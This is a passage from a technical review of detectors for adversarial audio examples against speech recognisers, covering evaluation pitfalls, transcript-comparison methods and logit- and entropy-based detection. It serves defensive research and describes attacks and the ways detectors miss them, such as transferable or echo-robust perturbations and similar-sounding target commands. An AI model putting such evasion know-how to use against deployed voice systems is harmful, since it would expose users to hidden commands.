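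The benign recordings also need to resemble the speech that the system will receive. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) examined a detector's false alarms on single spoken words. The recogniser had correctly identified 92.7% of the unflagged benign words, but only 40.4% of the flagged ones. A threshold set on clear audiobook speech may therefore produce more false alarms for people whose speech the recogniser already transcribes poorly, such as those in a noisy room.

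The alternative is to set the threshold using known attacks as well as benign recordings. *WaveGuard* picks the threshold that gives the best accuracy on a separate set of 50 adversarial and benign examples. Park and colleagues, whose detector adds random noise to the logits, searched for a noise level and threshold together, using 100 benign recordings and 100 attacks. The weakest noise setting missed 21% of the attacks and falsely flagged 4% of the benign recordings. A stronger setting missed no attacks but falsely flagged 16% of the benign recordings. They chose a setting between the two, which missed 1% and falsely flagged 3%.

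Pizarro and colleagues wanted a false alarm rate of at most 1% and a detection rate of at least 50%. When no threshold met both conditions, they dropped the limit on false alarms, which is why temporal dependency has seven false alarms in the first table. False alarm rates were much higher for three untargeted attacks. A vote among five simple detectors reached an average accuracy of 73.5% on these attacks but flagged 42% of benign recordings. A neural network was less accurate, at 69.1%, but flagged only 15%. The vote caught more attacks, but few people would keep using an assistant that flagged two in five ordinary commands.

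A threshold tuned on known attacks may not suit new ones. It also gives inflated results if researchers tune it on the recordings they use for the final test. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) calls this mistake biased parameter selection and recommends a separate validation set. Even then, the false alarm rate can shift. One *DistriBlock* detector with a 1% limit on false alarms flagged three of the 100 benign test recordings.

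### When attacks are rare

Suppose one command in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. A million commands then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign commands, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about 0.9%, are for actual attacks.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of commands that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

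$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Better detection hardly helps in this example. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the precision only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 48.7% |

This problem doesn't show up in a typical test set because half of the recordings are adversarial. With 100 attacks and 100 benign recordings, the same detector would produce 95 true alerts and one false one, for a precision of 99% and an accuracy of 97%. Both figures are correct for the test, but the test has one benign recording per attack, while the assumed traffic has 9,999. Measuring accuracy on the assumed traffic wouldn't help either, because the detector would score 99.0%, while one that never flagged anything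 would score 99.99%.

Rajaratnam and Kalita's best detector had a precision of 91.8% and a detection rate of 93.5% on 856 adversarial examples and 900 benign recordings. These figures imply roughly 70 false alarms, or about 8% of the benign recordings. At these rates, if one command in 10,000 were an attack, about one alert in 850 would be real.

Overlooking the rarity of attacks in this way is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. He finds that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still have false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, and that they rarely reach one in a thousand.

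The rate of one attack in 10,000 is only an illustration, and someone an attacker has targeted would face a higher one. How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. If an assistant just asks its owner to repeat the command, a 1% false alarm rate means one extra request per hundred commands, which many people might accept. If a security analyst has to investigate each alert, the same rate means about 106 investigations for every real attack.

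### High AUROC, weak detection

A detector for rare attacks has to work at a very low false alarm rate, and AUROC is a poor measure of performance there. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the score. A detector could catch no attacks until its false alarm rate reached 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

*DistriBlock* reports less extreme cases. On an English recogniser without a language model, temporal dependency had an AUROC of 0.97, but with one false alarm in 100 benign recordings it caught only 66% of attacks. Of two other detectors tested on the recogniser from the first table, the one with the lower AUROC caught more attacks. A simple classifier based on the recogniser's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.951 and caught 67 of 100 attacks with one false alarm. Noise flooding, Rajaratnam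 and Kalita's method, had an AUROC of 0.935 but caught 78 with no false alarms.

Arp and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with artificial data that has one positive case for every 100 negatives. The ROC curve looks excellent, yet the precision is too low for many security uses. AUROC still helps judge how well a score separates attacks from benign speech before anyone has chosen a threshold. A reader judging a working detector needs its detection rate at a stated false alarm rate.

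### How much 100 recordings can prove

A detector that catches every attack in a test may still miss some in use. If its true detection rate is $p$ and the test attacks are independent, it catches all $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the lowest true rate that a perfect result leaves plausible, known as a one-sided 95% confidence bound:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

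The detectors that caught 100 of 100 attacks and 50 of 50 attacks both score 100%, but the lower bounds on their true detection rates are 97.0% and 94.2%.

Small tests can be much less conclusive. Park and colleagues caught 15 of 16 published examples of one over-the-air attack, or 94%, but the corresponding lower bound on the true rate is only about 74%. They also caught all 500 examples of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which supports a true rate above 99.4%.

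The same reasoning applies to false alarms, where it matters more. If a detector raises no false alarms in 100 benign recordings, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, or nearly 30,000 false alarms in a million commands. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 benign recordings with no false alarms. Rajaratnam and Kalita's final test used 900, Park and colleagues used 500 in their larger tests, and many *DistriBlock* results use 100.

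These calculations account only for chance. Recordings from the same speaker, or attacks with the same target phrase, may succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *WaveGuard* drew its target phrases from a list of four, and Park and colleagues from a list of seven. Testing more examples of one attack also doesn't show how the detector would handle a different attack.

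### Comparing figures from different papers

Detection rates for the same method can vary widely between tests. For noise flooding, Rajaratnam and Kalita reported 93.5%, while Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer measured 47% on a Mandarin recogniser. Both results may be right, because the tests differed. The original test used a classifier that chose among ten words, an attack designed for that classifier, and a threshold that allowed about 8% false alarms. The later test used a recogniser that transcribes whole sentences, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and a threshold that produced 1% false alarms.

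Each of these differences can change a result considerably:

- **Recogniser.** Pizarro and colleagues tested their precision-based detector on twelve English recognisers with the same two kinds of attack. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98.
- **Attack.** In the tests of Park and colleagues, a detector that filters the audio caught every example of Carlini and Wagner's attack but missed 98.6% of the examples from one over-the-air attack.
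- **Utterance length.** The same researchers found that one version of temporal dependency falsely flagged 1.2% of recordings averaging 4.6 seconds, but 23.0% of those averaging 2.2 seconds. Studies that leave out short commands therefore make this method look better.
- **Threshold.** For an untargeted attack, two *WaveGuard* detectors had the same AUROC of 0.91 but accuracies of 88% and 83%.

Papers also differ in which recordings count as attacks. Rajaratnam and Kalita removed 128 of their 1,800 adversarial examples because the recogniser still identified the original word. If they had kept these examples, the detector might have missed many of them and scored lower, even though they were harmless.

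A ranking of detectors is meaningful only if they are tested on the same recordings, recogniser and attacks, at the same false alarm rate. Tests within one paper come closest, but the researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully than the rivals they reproduced. If they publish the counts of true and false positives and negatives, readers can at least work out the false alarm rate, the uncertainty in the results and the precision to expect for their own mix of benign and adversarial commands.

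## Detecting attacks by comparing transcripts

Many detectors use the difference between two transcripts of the same recording as their suspicion score. If someone clearly says "please call my sister tonight", a recogniser will usually write the same words after a little filtering or added noise, and so will a different recogniser. Adversarial examples tend to be more fragile. The attacker computes the perturbation for one recogniser and one exact waveform, and keeps it as quiet as possible, so a small change to either can keep the target phrase out of the transcript.

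The defender therefore obtains two transcripts of the same speech under different conditions, and flags the recording if they differ too much:

$$D(T_1, T_2) > t$$

Here $T_1$ is the transcript the recogniser would normally return, $T_2$ is the second transcript, $D$ is usually the WER or CER between them, and $t$ is the threshold. The second transcript can come from part of the recording, another recogniser or an altered copy of the audio.

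The best-known detectors of this kind date from 2018 to 2024. Most published tests of them used older recognisers, such as DeepSpeech and Google's Lingvo, and attackers who didn't know about the detector. Pizarro and colleagues re-tested some older detectors on newer recognisers in 2026, and warn that adaptive attacks can evade the detectors.

### Measuring the difference

An almost correct word in a short command raises the WER far more than the CER. On sentences, the choice between them seems to matter less. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) tried both with the same detector in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. WER gave an AUROC of 0.936 on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. CER gave 0.916 and 0.933. A third score, the length of the identical text at the start of both transcripts, did worse on both datasets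 (0.859 and 0.806), probably because one early mistake excludes all the text after it.

*WaveGuard* uses a version of CER that divides the number of edits by the length of the longer transcript. The order of the transcripts therefore doesn't affect the score, and the score can't exceed 100%.

None of these scores reflects meaning. Suppose a user says "lock the front door" and an attack turns it into "unlock the front door". Even if the transcript used for comparison is correct, the two differ by only one word in four, or two characters in about twenty, which is too little for most thresholds. In *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that their detector will probably fail when the spoken words resemble the attacker's command. They argue that it still restricts the attacker, who could previously hide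 any command in any recording. However, an attacker who can choose the recording can pick one whose words resemble the command.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Temporal dependency, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs only one recogniser and leaves the sound itself unaltered. It has four steps:

1. Cut the recording at a fixed fraction $k$ of its length, such as one half, and transcribe the first part alone.
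2. Transcribe the whole recording.
3. Keep only the beginning of the second transcript, up to the length of the first.
4. Compute the WER between these two texts and flag the recording if it exceeds the threshold.

Two of their examples, with $k$ at one half, show the difference:

| Recording | Beginning of the whole transcript | First half transcribed alone | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | then good bye said the rats | then good bye said the raps | 17% |
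| Adversarial | this is an | thes on adequate | 100% |

Cutting a benign recording in half damages only the word next to the cut. The attacker, however, optimised the adversarial noise to produce the target phrase from the whole recording. DeepSpeech processes speech both forwards and backwards, so sound in the second half can affect the letters it outputs for the first. Without the second half, the remaining noise no longer has the effect the attacker intended.

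Yang and colleagues tested the method against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, using 50 recordings from each of the two collections. The recordings averaged about four seconds. They reported AUROC but no false alarm rate. Moving the cut to four fifths of the recording raised the AUROC on LibriSpeech from 0.930 to 0.955 with WER, and from 0.933 to 0.969 with CER. A small neural network trained directly to separate adversarial from ordinary audio reached only 0.645 on LibriSpeech, so the comparison provided information that the network had not learned.

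The method also flagged all 25 adversarial songs made for Kaldi, an older open-source recogniser. With so few examples, the true detection rate could be as low as 89%.

The method fails on very short commands because they leave too little text to compare. Half of "lock the door" may be transcribed as "lock th", which has one wrong word out of two, for a WER of 50%. The same kind of damage gave a WER of 17% in the longer benign example above. With a single word such as "stop", the cut falls inside the only word. The recogniser may write a different word, which causes a false alarm, or nothing at all, which leaves no text to compare. Yang and colleagues left a set of one-second commands out of their detection test for this reason. Park and colleagues found more false alarms on shorter recordings, which fits this explanation.

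A larger test gave less favourable results. In *FIRM*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2021) made 1,000 adversarial examples for DeepSpeech from 100 recordings, with ten target phrases for each. Temporal dependency caught 60.9% of them at a 20% false alarm rate, and its AUROC was 0.70. Tao and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier test's small size and use of only three target phrases. On Lingvo, an attention-based recogniser, the method caught 98.8% of examples from the same attack at a 2.0% false alarm rate. But against a version of the psychoacoustic attack designed to survive room echoes, it caught only 34.9%, at a 9.8% false alarm rate.

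*DistriBlock* later measured AUROCs on two English recognisers, and these were again above 0.9. The method can clearly work on full sentences, but its performance depends so much on the recogniser and the attack that neither the best nor the worst figure reliably predicts how well it will work on a new system.

### Comparing different recognisers

Zeng and colleagues based their detector, MVP-EARS, on multiversion programming, a technique dating from 1977. Engineers write several programs independently to the same specification, run them together and compare the results, since separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Flight control software uses the same principle. MVP-EARS uses recognisers built by different organisations as the independent versions.

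In one example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the attack makes DeepSpeech 0.1.0 transcribe it as "A sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's recognisers transcribe the spoken words correctly. The next version of DeepSpeech, 0.1.1, outputs "I wish you live", which is wrong but far from the target phrase.

MVP-EARS first converts each word in the transcripts into a code for its pronunciation, so that words that sound similar match even when their spellings differ. It then computes the Jaro–Winkler similarity between the main recogniser's transcript and each of the others. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on shared characters in nearby positions, with extra weight for a matching start. A trained classifier uses these scores to classify the audio as adversarial or benign.

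The test used 2,400 benign recordings from a clean part of LibriSpeech and 2,400 adversarial examples, all of which fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. Of these, 1,800 came from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and 600 from a black-box attack that could insert only two words. The results varied with the recognisers used for comparison:

| Compared with DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Attacks missed |
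|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

A false alarm rate of 0.04% is about one recording in 2,400. Most detectors have far higher rates, but if only one command in 10,000 were an attack, about four in five alerts would still be false. The detector doesn't alter the transcript the user receives. When the two versions of DeepSpeech ran in parallel, it added only 0.065 seconds to an average transcription time of 8.8 seconds. The defender still needs a second recogniser, and Amazon's service was slow to return its transcripts.

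These results depend on attacks not transferring between recognisers. Zeng and colleagues tried two published ways of making examples that would fool a second recogniser, and neither worked. In one case, changing a single Kaldi setting broke the attack. To prepare for better attacks, they also simulated examples that transfer, without making new audio. For each simulated attack meant to fool Google's recogniser as well, they gave that pair of recognisers a similarity score taken at random from benign recordings, because both would write the same target phrase.

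The detector trained on ordinary attacks caught 99.8% of simulated examples that fooled one of the three extra recognisers, but only 30% to 65% of those that fooled two. After training on simulated examples as well, it caught 97.9% of the attacks that fooled two, but its false alarm rate rose to 3.5%. If an attack fooled every recogniser, all the transcripts would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

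Researchers, including Abdullah and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, disagree on how likely a recording that fools one recogniser is to fool another. *WaveGuard* describes a later attack, Devil's Whisper, that hid commands in music and succeeded with 98% of them on commercial assistants from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. To evade MVP-EARS, a single recording would have to fool several recognisers, which is harder than fooling each with its own recording. Still, using independently developed recognisers looks like weaker protection than it did in 2018.

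### Altering the audio and transcribing it again

A defender with only one recogniser can alter the audio at the front end and compare the transcripts of both versions.

*WaveGuard* (2021) tests five ways of altering the audio:

- **Quantisation** rounds each sample of the waveform to one of 64 levels.
- **Down-sampling** reduces 16,000 samples a second to 6,000, then estimates the missing ones.
- **Filtering** makes the lowest and highest frequencies much quieter.
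- **Mel inversion** reduces the audio to 80 frequency bands on the mel scale and rebuilds a waveform from them. The original phase, meaning the timing of the sound waves, is lost and has to be estimated.
- **Linear predictive coding** models each sample as a weighted sum of the previous 20. It keeps the weights, which describe the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract, and rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through them.

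The experimenters made 100 pairs of benign and adversarial recordings from Common Voice for each of four attacks. Two of the attacks targeted DeepSpeech: Carlini and Wagner's, and a universal attack that adds the same noise to any recording to garble its transcript. The other two were psychoacoustic attacks on Lingvo, one of them designed to survive playback in a room. The table gives the detection accuracy for each:

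| Alteration | Carlini and Wagner | Psychoacoustic | Psychoacoustic, for playback | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Down-sampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The universal attack is harder to detect because it has no target phrase. When altering the audio defeats a targeted attack, the transcript changes from the attacker's sentence to something close to the speaker's. A universal attack only distorts the speaker's words, so the transcripts before and after the alteration have more in common.

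The high scores for the playback attack may not extend to other over-the-air attacks. In tests by Park and colleagues, a filter-based detector missed nearly all examples of one such attack. The playback attack in *WaveGuard* also produced its target phrase in only 47% of attempts.

For most of the alterations, the AUROC fell when the alteration was too weak to remove the target phrase or strong enough to change benign transcripts as well. The user still receives the transcript of the original audio, so only false alarms reduce accuracy on benign speech. The delay is small if the recogniser processes both versions in parallel. Quantisation took 0.001 seconds and linear predictive coding took 0.781 seconds, compared with 2.54 seconds for DeepSpeech itself.

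#### Random filters

A fixed alteration gives an attacker a fixed target to plan for. FIRM, the detector of Tao and colleagues, therefore uses a filter that changes at random throughout the recording. In its standard form, it replaces each sample $x_i$ with

$$y_i = c_0 x_i + c_1 x_{i-1} + c_2 x_{i-2} + c_3 y_{i-1} + c_4 y_{i-2}$$

The filter's output $y_i$ is a weighted average of the current sample, the two samples before it and the filter's last two outputs. For every sample, the filter draws five new random weights and scales them to add up to one. The averaging smooths the waveform and so weakens high frequencies, where much of the noise from psychoacoustic attacks lies. The detector then computes the WER between the transcripts of the filtered and unfiltered audio.

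Tao and colleagues compared the random filter with one whose weights stay the same. They used 1,000 examples for each of the first three attacks below, and 200 recordings tested in 100 simulated rooms for the last:

| Recogniser and attack | Fixed filter: detected / false alarms | Random filter: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner | 98.1% / 5.0% | 95.3% / 5.7% |
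| Lingvo, Carlini and Wagner | 100% / 0% | 99.9% / 0% |
| Lingvo, psychoacoustic | 100% / 0% | 99.9% / 0% |
| Lingvo, psychoacoustic, for playback | 79.4% / 9.7% | 87.1% / 5.7% |

Randomness improved detection of only the playback attack and slightly reduced detection of the others. Its main purpose is to make the filter harder for attackers to plan for, which these figures don't measure.

The results also somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each attack, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack will come. For the random filter, the threshold was a WER of 90% or 93% in the first three rows but 64% in the last. With a threshold of 90% throughout, the detector would catch at most 87.1% of the playback attacks, and probably fewer.

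#### Adding noise until the output changes

Noise flooding, Rajaratnam and Kalita's method, adds increasingly loud random noise to a recording and reruns the recogniser each time until its output changes. The noise level at which the output first changes is the score, and a low score suggests an attack.

Rajaratnam and Kalita, whose test used only single words, also tried confining the noise to different frequency bands. Adding noise below 2,000 hertz, where most speech information lies, detected 94.5% of attacks with 88.3% precision. Adding noise between 6,000 and 8,000 hertz detected 91.5% with 82.0% precision. Their best detector combined the scores from all the bands.

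Noise flooding is slow because the recogniser has to run again each time the noise is increased. It's also harder to apply to sentences. A classifier's answer either changes or stays the same, but a long transcript may lose one letter after very little noise, even if the audio is benign. This may partly explain why noise flooding did less well in *DistriBlock*'s tests on full sentences.

#### Adding noise and removing it

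Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, used a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise gradually. The detector first adds noise to the waveform $x_0$:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\; \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_n$ falls with each of the $n$ steps. The researchers chose two steps, which gives an $\bar\alpha_2$ of about 0.9997 and added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017, on a scale where samples usually lie between −1 and 1. The model then removes the noise and, ideally, the adversarial change with it. The detector flags the recording if the CER between the transcripts before and after this treatment exceeds 57%.

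They attacked 900 Common Voice recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method, using a later version of DeepSpeech and one target phrase for each of three recording lengths. A tenth of the data served to choose the settings, and the rest gave these results:

| Length | Detection rate | False alarm rate | AUROC | CER on benign speech, before and after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | 98% | 24% | 0.92 | 22.0%, 34.7% |
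| 3–4 seconds | 94% | 19% | 0.90 | 14.0%, 32.7% |
| 6–7 seconds | 96% | 23% | 0.89 | 13.9%, 35.2% |

The detection rates are high, but the detector also flagged about one benign recording in five because the treatment damages ordinary speech along with the attack (last column). Recordings that pass keep their original transcripts, so the treatment affects users only through false alarms and delay. Detection took 2.2 to 8.4 seconds per recording, three to four times as long as DeepSpeech alone.

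The detector can also flag a recording when the attack fails to produce the exact target phrase. Almost 29% of the attacks on the shortest recordings failed in this way, but the detector flagged 98% of these recordings, so it must have flagged most of the failed attacks too.

### When ordinary speech also changes

All these methods assume that benign transcripts stay much the same between transcriptions. The recogniser doesn't have to be accurate, because a word that it mishears in the same way both times causes no disagreement. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSpeech's WER on benign audio was 27.5% for Common Voice and 3.05% for LibriSpeech, but temporal dependency had almost the same AUROC on both.

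Comparing different recognisers gives less protection of this kind, because they make different mistakes. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi as the second recogniser, the accuracy of MVP-EARS fell below 80%, which they attributed to Kaldi's poor transcription of benign speech. Even two good recognisers may spell the same sounds differently. The detector falsely flagged 38 of 480 benign recordings when it used Google's and Amazon's recognisers and a simple measure of shared text. Converting the words to pronunciation codes before comparing them reduced this to three. The codes match for "their" and "there", but still differ for "fifteen" and "fifty".

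Noise provides the clearest evidence against the assumption. Zeng and colleagues added ordinary noise, with about four times the power of the speech, to 118 benign recordings. People could still understand the words, but the recogniser's WER rose above 80%. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms on clean speech, the detector flagged more than 90% of the noisy recordings, whichever extra recogniser it used. The researchers counted this as successful detection of untargeted attacks, but nobody had computed the noise to mislead a recogniser. A person speaking beside loud machinery could produce much the same recording, and for that person the false alarm rate would be above 90%.

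Milder noise can also make recognisers' transcripts differ. Pizarro and colleagues added the same level of noise to English speech for two recognisers that both used a language model. One recogniser's WER rose from 4.23% to 5.68%, and the other's from 3.10% to 11.87%. Their transcripts of the noisy speech must therefore have differed by at least six words per hundred spoken. That difference alone would trigger few false alarms, but it makes benign speech harder to distinguish from attacks.

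The same reasoning applies to altered audio, because an alteration that raises the WER by 15 points must change the transcript by at least that much. When Yang and colleagues rounded the waveform to 256 levels, the WER rose only from 3.05% to 3.5% on LibriSpeech, but from 27.5% to 42.9% on Common Voice. Down-sampling had the opposite pattern, adding almost nine points on LibriSpeech and fewer than four on Common Voice. Alterations therefore don't always do more damage to recordings that are already hard to transcribe, and the defender has to measure the effect of each one.

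Detection can still work when benign transcripts change a lot, provided that adversarial ones change even more. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Common Voice, rounding to 64 levels, the setting in *WaveGuard*, raised the benign CER from 14.3% to 47.2%. *WaveGuard* still reports 98.5% detection accuracy with this setting against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The threshold has to be high enough to tolerate the change in benign transcripts, which lets through any attack that changes the transcript less. Some benign recordings may exceed even a very high threshold. On DeepSpeech, 5.7% of them had a WER above 93% between the transcripts with and without FIRM's random filter.

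These results do not show whether false alarms are more common for some accents. Zeng and colleagues used only speakers with US accents in their noise test, and the other results combine all speakers into one false alarm rate. Common Voice contains many kinds of speaker, but an average over 100 or 900 recordings can hide a much higher rate for one group. An accent that was rare in a recogniser's training data could make its transcripts less stable, or it could lead to the same mistakes every time, which would not trigger a single-recogniser detector. A comparison between recognisers seems more likely to raise false alarms for such speakers, because the systems may have been trained on different voices. A tester would need to measure the false alarm rate separately for each accent, using the threshold intended for everyone.

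## Detecting attacks from the recogniser's internal scores

A transcript includes the winning symbols but not the scores of the others. An attack that produces an ordinary sentence may still produce unusual scores, so several detectors examine the logits, the probabilities derived from them, or the activity of the network's hidden layers.

### Why an attack might leave traces

In the clip that sounds like "hello world" but is transcribed as "open the door", the attacker wants people to keep hearing the spoken words, so most of the sound still supports "hello world". The added noise has to outweigh that evidence without masking it. The symbols of the target phrase may therefore score only slightly higher than those of the spoken words.

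Park and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. They measured the gap between the largest logit and the next largest ones in 50 benign recordings and 50 adversarial examples. The gap between the largest and second-largest logits clustered around 4 to 6 in the adversarial examples, but varied more in benign speech and was often larger, reaching about 10. The gap between the largest and third-largest logits separated the two groups more clearly.

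These measurements fit the conjecture but don't prove it, since they don't show whether the runner-up symbols spell the original words. The attack's objective may also contribute. The softmax turns a difference in logits into a ratio of probabilities, so a symbol that leads by 5 is about 148 times as probable as the runner-up. Widening the lead to 10 would make it about 22,000 times as probable but would hardly reduce the attacker's loss, which is already close to zero at a lead of 5. An attacker who also wants to keep the noise quiet therefore has little reason to widen the lead.

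### Logit noising

A narrow lead doesn't show in the transcript, because the same symbol wins either way. Park and colleagues reveal it by disturbing the logits:

1. Run the acoustic model once and decode its logits as usual.
2. Add a random number to every logit, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.
3. Decode the altered logits and compute the CER between the new transcript and the usual one.
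4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are four noisy transcripts, and flag the recording if their average CER exceeds 60%.

The user still receives the usual transcript. Only the decoder runs again, so the method needs less computation than altering the audio and repeating the whole transcription.

#### The inversion probability

The noise matters when it lifts a losing symbol above the winner, which Park and colleagues call an inversion. If a symbol trails by $c$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of an inversion is

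$$P(c) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both logits receive noise. Park and colleagues average this probability over the gaps they find in sample recordings, then combine the results for the second-largest logit, the third-largest and so on:

$$P_{\text{total}} = 1 - \prod_{k \ge 2} \left(1 - P_k\right)$$

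Here $P_k$ is the probability that the $k$-th largest logit overtakes the largest. Two invented frames show the effect when $\sigma$ is 3 and only two rivals are close enough to matter:

| Frame | Gap to second, chance of inversion | Gap to third, chance of inversion | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 5, 11.9% | 6, 7.9% | 18.9% |
| Benign | 10, 0.9% | 12, 0.2% | 1.2% |

DeepSpeech produces 50 frames a second, so a two-second recording made of such frames would have about 19 inversions if it were adversarial and one if it were benign. The formula slightly overstates the total because it treats the inversions as independent, although each depends on the noise added to the same leading logit. Some inversions also don't change the text, for instance when the new top-scoring letter repeats the one beside it and CTC merges the two.

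With the same amount of noise, Park and colleagues estimated inversion probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45 for two kinds of attack, and 0.02 and 0.24 for benign audio. The 0.24 was presumably for speech recorded from a loudspeaker. Raising the standard deviation of the noise to 5 increased the attack probabilities to 0.71 and 0.75, and the benign ones to 0.39 and 0.46. More noise therefore breaks more attacks but makes benign speech harder to distinguish from them.

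In one of the paper's examples, a benign transcript changes from "fresh nell" to "fresh gnell", a character error rate (CER) of 10%. In another, an adversarial transcript changes from "is advers" to "iesi hiayof vverse". The CER is at least 100% because the new text is twice as long.

#### Tests on DeepSpeech

Park and colleagues claim 100% accuracy on attacks fed in as files and over 95% on attacks played over the air. The number of recordings behind these figures varies a great deal:

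| Attack | Delivery | Adversarial examples missed | Benign recordings flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | File | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 100% |
| Taori and colleagues (black-box) | File | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 100% |
| Weighted sampling | File | 0 of 11 | 0 of 6 | 100% |
| Yakura and Sakuma | Over the air | 7 of 500 | 3 of 500 | 99.0% |
| Metamorph | Over the air | 1 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 95.0% |

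The evidence for the claim about over-the-air attacks comes mainly from the test on Yakura and Sakuma's attack, since the Metamorph test had only 20 recordings and reached exactly 95%. In the larger test, the researchers played adversarial and benign audio through a loudspeaker in one small room and recorded it on a phone about half a metre away. Results could differ with more distant microphones or in noisier rooms.

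Still, the result on Yakura and Sakuma's attack is impressive, because transcript comparison did poorly there. Temporal dependency missed about 60% of the examples. A detector that adds simulated room echoes to the audio did better, but missed 10.6% and had a 2.0% false-positive rate. Yakura and Sakuma designed their noise to survive echoes and filtering, which probably explains why disturbing the waveform often failed to expose it. The attack was evidently still detectable from the logits.

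The researchers chose the number of noisy transcripts using the same recordings as in the final test. They compared one, two, four and eight transcripts on the 500 examples of Yakura and Sakuma's attack, and the table shows the figures for four. This probably didn't inflate the result, because eight did better, with only two missed attacks and two false alarms. They chose four to save time.

All the tests used one early version of DeepSpeech, so it is less clear how well the method would work on other recognisers. Park and colleagues expect similar behaviour because the method needs only logits, but the noise level would have to suit the scale of each network's logits. Attention-based recognisers such as Whisper pose a further difficulty, because once the noise changes one token, the part of the network that generates the text has to recompute all the later scores.

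Park and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack. They predict that making the target phrase resist noise in the logits would take too much computation, but give no measurements to support this.

Adding noise to the logits sometimes restored the original words when the adversarial change was subtle, but not when it was large, so logit noising remains a way to flag attacks.

### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

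Logit noising tests how easily a recogniser's choice changes. Entropy measures how uncertain the choice was in the first place, with no added noise and no second transcript. If the recogniser gives symbol $i$ the probability $p^{(t)}(i)$ at output step $t$, the entropy of that step is

$$H\big(p^{(t)}\big) = -\sum_{i} p^{(t)}(i)\,\log p^{(t)}(i)$$

and the mean entropy of a recording with $T$ steps is

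$$\bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p^{(t)}\big)$$

Entropy is zero if one symbol has all the probability, and highest if all symbols are equally likely. With four symbols and natural logarithms, the highest possible value is 1.39:

| Distribution | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Uncertain | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 |

The same symbol has the highest probability in both rows, so greedy decoding would produce the same text. The mean entropy is 0.28 for a recording with nine confident steps and one uncertain step, and 0.72 for one with five of each.

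The narrow leads that Park and colleagues observed also raise entropy. If only two symbols compete, a logit gap of 10 gives an entropy of about 0.0005 and a gap of 5 gives about 0.04. The second figure is about 80 times the first, though still tiny because the leading symbol has a probability of over 99%.

#### A forerunner on spoken digits

Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, applied entropy to a hybrid recogniser. In this design, a neural network estimates which small unit of a word each frame belongs to, and a separate statistical model, the hidden Markov model, joins the units into words. Their recogniser was deliberately simple. It handled only sequences of spoken digits, and its network chose among 95 units.

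The detector scored each recording by its highest entropy at any step rather than its mean entropy, so one very uncertain step was enough to make a recording suspicious. The threshold was set using a normal distribution fitted to the scores of 1,000 benign recordings. On another 1,000 benign recordings and 1,000 adversarial examples from a white-box targeted attack, the detector's AUROC was 0.989. It rose to 0.997 when the attack's noise had to be quieter.

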